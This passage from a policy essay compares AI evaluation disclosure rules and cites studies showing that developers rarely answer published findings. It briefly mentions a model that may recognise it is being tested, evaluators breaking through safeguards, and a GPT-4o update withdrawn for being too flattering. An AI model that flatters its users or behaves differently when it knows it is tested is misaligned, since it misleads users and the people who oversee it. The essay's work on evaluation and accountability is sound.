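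Staufer and colleagues' table shows better coverage than their conclusion suggests. Of the 21 frameworks, 12 covered at least five of the nine items. The other nine frameworks, all from governments or international summits, covered two or fewer. The Seoul commitments covered one, and the laws or bills of South Korea and Brazil covered none. The companies' own policies covered five to eight, but they were scored by a different rule, so the comparison isn't exact.

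Only the EU received full marks among the six regulatory regimes. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the survey, was also a vice-chair of a working group that wrote the EU's Code. This probably made little difference because the scoring was simple, but a mention of a topic earned the same point as detailed instructions. The survey used the Code's third draft.

The final Code fills much of the gap, at least for the AI Office. A signatory must describe the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outside ones, and attach any outside reports that confidentiality agreements allow. The Code doesn't specifically require it to say what it paid the outside testers. The public summary needn't contain any of this. SB 53 requires a large developer to state how far outsiders were involved, but "Alder Testing evaluated the model" might satisfy that requirement without telling readers that Alder had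 five days and no time for tuning.

### The argument over compulsion

Advocates of mandatory checks argue that publication isn't enough. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence. It warns that without required third-party verification, SB 53 may be enforced only in egregious cases. That seems likely, since the attorney general has no routine way to discover a subtle omission.

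Voluntary disclosure also puts candid developers at a disadvantage. If Larch 3's developer publishes the 35% result, its model looks more dangerous than a rival model whose developer never ran the test or hid the result. A rule that applies to both developers removes much of that disadvantage. Unlike a pledge, it can also cover the companies least interested in volunteering.

Opponents have good arguments too. Wang and colleagues criticise voluntary measures but acknowledge that they let companies try different approaches and follow similar practices across countries with different laws. Such measures also let companies aim for something other than the lowest legal risk, which matters for evaluation cards because some of the most useful passages in published cards admit that a test had flaws or that a model might have recognised that it was being tested. A lawyer worried about a fine for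 misleading statements might cut such a passage or make it too vague to be called false. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce this danger, but companies may still be cautious.

Another objection is that the tests aren't good enough to write into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) favours outside assessment in principle, because it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it also says that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. If a law named particular benchmarks, developers could spend money on tests that had already become too easy for their models.

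This is a strong argument against fixing the tests in law, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to keep honest records of whatever tests they run. The Code already requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Extending that duty to every large developer would cost little and make later checks possible. Compulsory audits of model safety can reasonably wait until there are more auditors and better methods, but audits of whether a company told the truth about its tests could start sooner.

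### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Who writes what | What the public sees | What they may remove | Who checks | Penalty for silence | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them; signatories write a Model Report | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | From the summary: sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards. From the AI Office's copy: only what national security law requires | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office and experts whom the Commission appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same maximum, most clearly for false answers to formal requests |
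| California SB 53 | Frontier developers write a basic report; large ones add risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The report | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | No routine checker; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers write safety frameworks and reports | The published versions | Much the same as in California | A state oversight office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The same |
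| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatories write a safety framework and explain any role for outsiders | The framework | Details that would increase risk, and some commercial information | Nobody with formal powers | None | None in the commitments |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Signatories set up internal controls and a board committee | No legal duty to publish | No legal limit | An external auditor | None | None in the Accord |

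## Does publication change what developers do?

Most of these laws and promises require developers to publish something. For a published document to make a model safer, someone must read it and notice a fault, and someone with influence over the developer must react. The developer must then act, and an outsider must confirm that the action worked.

If each of those five steps followed the one before it 70% of the time, only 24% of published faults would lead to action (0.7⁴), and only 17% to confirmed action (0.7⁵). The 70% is invented, but the example shows how a chain of fairly reliable steps can still fail most of the time.

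### Where the chain can break

Many people won't read a long document, so they will know GPT-6 Astra only from OpenAI's short overview. Even those who read everything can't notice what the developer left out, such as run B of Larch 3's test.

Some faults also attract much more attention than others. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that findings about a frightening new ability do well with the media, company founders and social media users, which pressures evaluators to look for them. A safeguard that fails one time in fifty makes a duller story, even if its failures matter more to the people who rely on it.

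The people who notice a fault may have no influence over the developer. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes a workshop where the researcher and auditor Deb Raji listed barriers to auditing AI, including the audited company's lack of accountability and auditors' lack of protection against retaliation.

A developer that hears the criticism may still have no rule for deciding how to respond. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. A score of 35% doesn't commit a developer to any action unless the framework sets a threshold, and teams can leave the problem to one another when nobody is named to decide.

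If the developer does act, outsiders often can't confirm it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its promises to share evaluation results but only 50% for replication, because the policy didn't require third parties to repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues note that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks.

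### What followed 1,120 findings

The most direct evidence on whether published evaluations prompt a response comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations on the most advanced models, then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

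| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific, proportionate and public company response | 154 (86.0%) |
| Of the 211 adverse findings, those with documented uptake in policy | 40 (19%) |
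| Cases of binding action | 1 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own public safety frameworks, so developers can't easily dismiss these findings as concerns that only outsiders share.

A developer's action counts as a response only if the developer publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The mitigation must also be proportionate to the risk. Suppose Alder Testing publishes a way round Larch 3's safeguards. Quietly blocking the method wouldn't count, nor would a general announcement of "improved safeguards". Stating "We have blocked the method that Alder reported in March" would count if the fix was proportionate.

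The 86% may therefore overstate the share of dangerous faults that developers ignored. If they had secretly repaired half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, so Casper and colleagues claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

An example from outside AI shows how misleading a missing response can be. The New York City Comptroller followed up an earlier audit of the city's Equal Employment Practices Commission. The commission had disagreed with two of the audit's three recommendations and hadn't answered the third, but it had carried out all three. Anyone judging by its replies would have concluded that it had acted on none of them.

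The study probably also misses many of the cases where evaluators have the most influence. Patricia Paskov, who works on evaluation standards, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides whether to release a model. A fault that the developer fixes during this cycle may never appear as an adverse finding in a published report.

Other problems could make the estimate too low or too high. Developers had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out, so the study may have missed later responses. It may also have counted repairs that a developer credited to an evaluator but had already planned, or announced repairs that didn't work.

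Deciding what counts as a "specific" or "proportionate" response also takes judgement. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined what the world's largest companies say about AI risks. Its human coders often disagreed about which mitigation a company had reported, with agreement scores ranging from 0.24 to 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. They disagreed partly because the draft categories were hard to tell apart and partly because the companies' statements contained too little information. Casper and colleagues had a simpler question to answer, but they relied on the same sort of corporate prose.

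The results still show a serious failure. If a developer fixes a fault secretly, customers can't tell whether their version still has it, and other developers don't learn how to fix it in their own models.

The figure for binding action is less likely to be an undercount, because governments don't usually issue binding orders in secret. One case among 211 findings suggests that the people with the most power over developers rarely use it. But policy is slow, and some of the 40 cases of uptake may lead to firmer rules later. California has already gone further in regulating the evaluators themselves. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators.

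### Two changes that outsiders could trace

Some findings lead to visible changes. For example, OpenAI altered GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke through them. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so it couldn't confirm that the changes worked.

OpenAI also withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it was too flattering and agreeable, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI says it can roll back a model quickly worldwide. But the company acted on its own finding, so the case is stronger evidence that it can correct a model than that outside reports lead it to do so.

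### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies on publication to change what employers do. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the results by race and sex. They must post the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law doesn't ban biased tools. It was meant to let applicants avoid employers with bad results, which would give those employers a reason to choose fairer software.

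For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for posted audits and notices to applicants in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so rates may differ among other employers.

The researchers couldn't show that any particular employer without a published audit had broken the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight each employer gives the output, and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26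 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't.

The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding no documents from an employer. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. It might also have posted the documents somewhere obscure or sent the notice to applicants privately. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance" because they could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't.

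The absence of a published audit can even mean that the law worked. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but did not use them for New York jobs, in order to comply. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a case where an employer has an audit and is hiding it. The employer's decision also doesn't prove that New York applicants are treated more fairly, because no law requires employers to disclose the biases of human recruiters.

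The audits that employers posted were suspiciously good. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, its impact ratio is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Hiding bad results would produce this pattern, though the evidence doesn't prove that employers did so.

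The city's enforcement didn't fill the gap. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quotes the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless". A state audit published in December 2025 found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial compliance guide, reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, where the city agency had found one. The agency struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted audits, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

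AI developers have less room to claim that a law doesn't apply to them, because there are few of them and it is well known which models they sell. But when they don't report a particular test, it is just as hard to tell why.

### When candour costs more than silence

New York employers had a good financial reason not to publish their audits. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit could become evidence in one. No federal safe harbour protected employers that published a bad result, so a lawyer could reasonably have advised a client that it was safer not to comply with the city's law.

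Larch 3's developer might do a similar calculation. Suppose publishing the 35% from run B would cost it $5 million in sales, while being caught hiding it would cost $20 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the result costs $2 million on average. Publishing becomes cheaper if the chance of discovery rises above 25%, or if the cost of publishing falls below $2 million.

Publicity makes the problem worse. Leicht argues that dramatic findings attract the most attention. If so, when a developer searches hardest for dangerous abilities, most of the alarming headlines about its product will come from its own findings.

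Openness can also help a company earn a better safety grade. The Future of Life Institute's safety index is based largely on public information, so companies that disclose more give graders more to credit. Sabina Nong of the institute, quoted in Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025), said the top-ranked companies were doing more in a publicly transparent way. The best grade was still only a C+, and the index doesn't show whether customers or investors reward openness.

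Software security offers a better approach. At the 2024 workshop, Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, argued that every system has vulnerabilities and that the best anyone can do is prepare for them. His company sells programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, so he benefits if others agree, but his attitude is sensible. If readers expected every card to contain some bad results, they would be suspicious of a card with none.

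Documents that change nothing can do harm beyond wasting effort. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. In its view, developers can release a model unless outsiders prove it dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe. The criticism is fair when evaluators publish their findings and nobody has to respond. It is a less persuasive argument against evaluations themselves, because a developer that had to prove its model safe would also need them.

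It is hard to say whether it is worse for developers to leave published findings unanswered or to be afraid to run or publish tests, because an unanswered finding at least leaves a public record. A rule that only increased the punishment for bad results would probably make developers answer more findings and disclose fewer. Penalties under any duty to respond should therefore be much heavier for silence and false answers than for an honestly reported bad result.

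### What would oblige an answer

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation organisations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

US transport law imposes a duty of this kind. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and to give reasons for any refusal. The board's recommendations aren't binding, but the department must take a public position on them.

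A deadline for AI developers would need to be shorter than 90 days, perhaps 30, because a developer may replace the model within 90 days of a finding. The period should begin when the developer receives the finding. A dangerous attack method might have to stay secret until the developer has blocked it, so starting the deadline at publication would reward delay.

The workload looks manageable. The 179 findings of significant risk appeared over 42 months, or about four a month across all developers. A duty to reply would encourage people to submit more, including some trivial complaints, so it should cover only findings that meet published criteria. Developers' own safety frameworks, which Casper and colleagues used to identify adverse findings, would be a good initial source for those criteria.

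The developer should be free to refuse a change if it explains why. This approach, known as comply or explain, suits AI because evaluators make mistakes and a repair can do more harm than the fault. A safeguard that blocks every question about viruses, for example, would also stop doctors from getting help. But companies could offer empty explanations. Nobody was in a position to challenge the 23 New York employers who said that the law didn't apply to them. An AI developer should have to identify the finding, state which part it disputes and supply evidence that the evaluator can answer in public.

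Promised repairs also need a follow-up test, preferably by the evaluator who found the fault. If Alder tries its attack 60 more times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Alder would need about 300 failed attempts to lower that limit to 1%. It should also try variations of the attack, because the developer might have blocked only the exact wording in Alder's report.

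A regulator's right to ask questions matters most when there is no published finding for a developer to answer. New York's agency depended on complaints and could not investigate on its own. A regulator for AI could demand the missing information, order another test or warn other developers to look for the same fault. The European Commission already has many of these powers over the most capable models.

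Questions for developers also need consequences. When the White House was considering a federal review of new models in May 2026, Hatheway objected that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight (*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). She contrasted AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is imperfect because a drug's formula stays the same after approval, while a developer can change its model a week later, so follow-up is more important for AI.

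Regulators could still protect candid developers. If Larch 3's developer reports run B promptly and answers questions about it truthfully, a regulator could restrict the model without fining the company for the bad result. The developer shouldn't get complete immunity, because people harmed by the model may need the same report to win compensation. But it should always be worse off if the regulator learns about run B from someone else.
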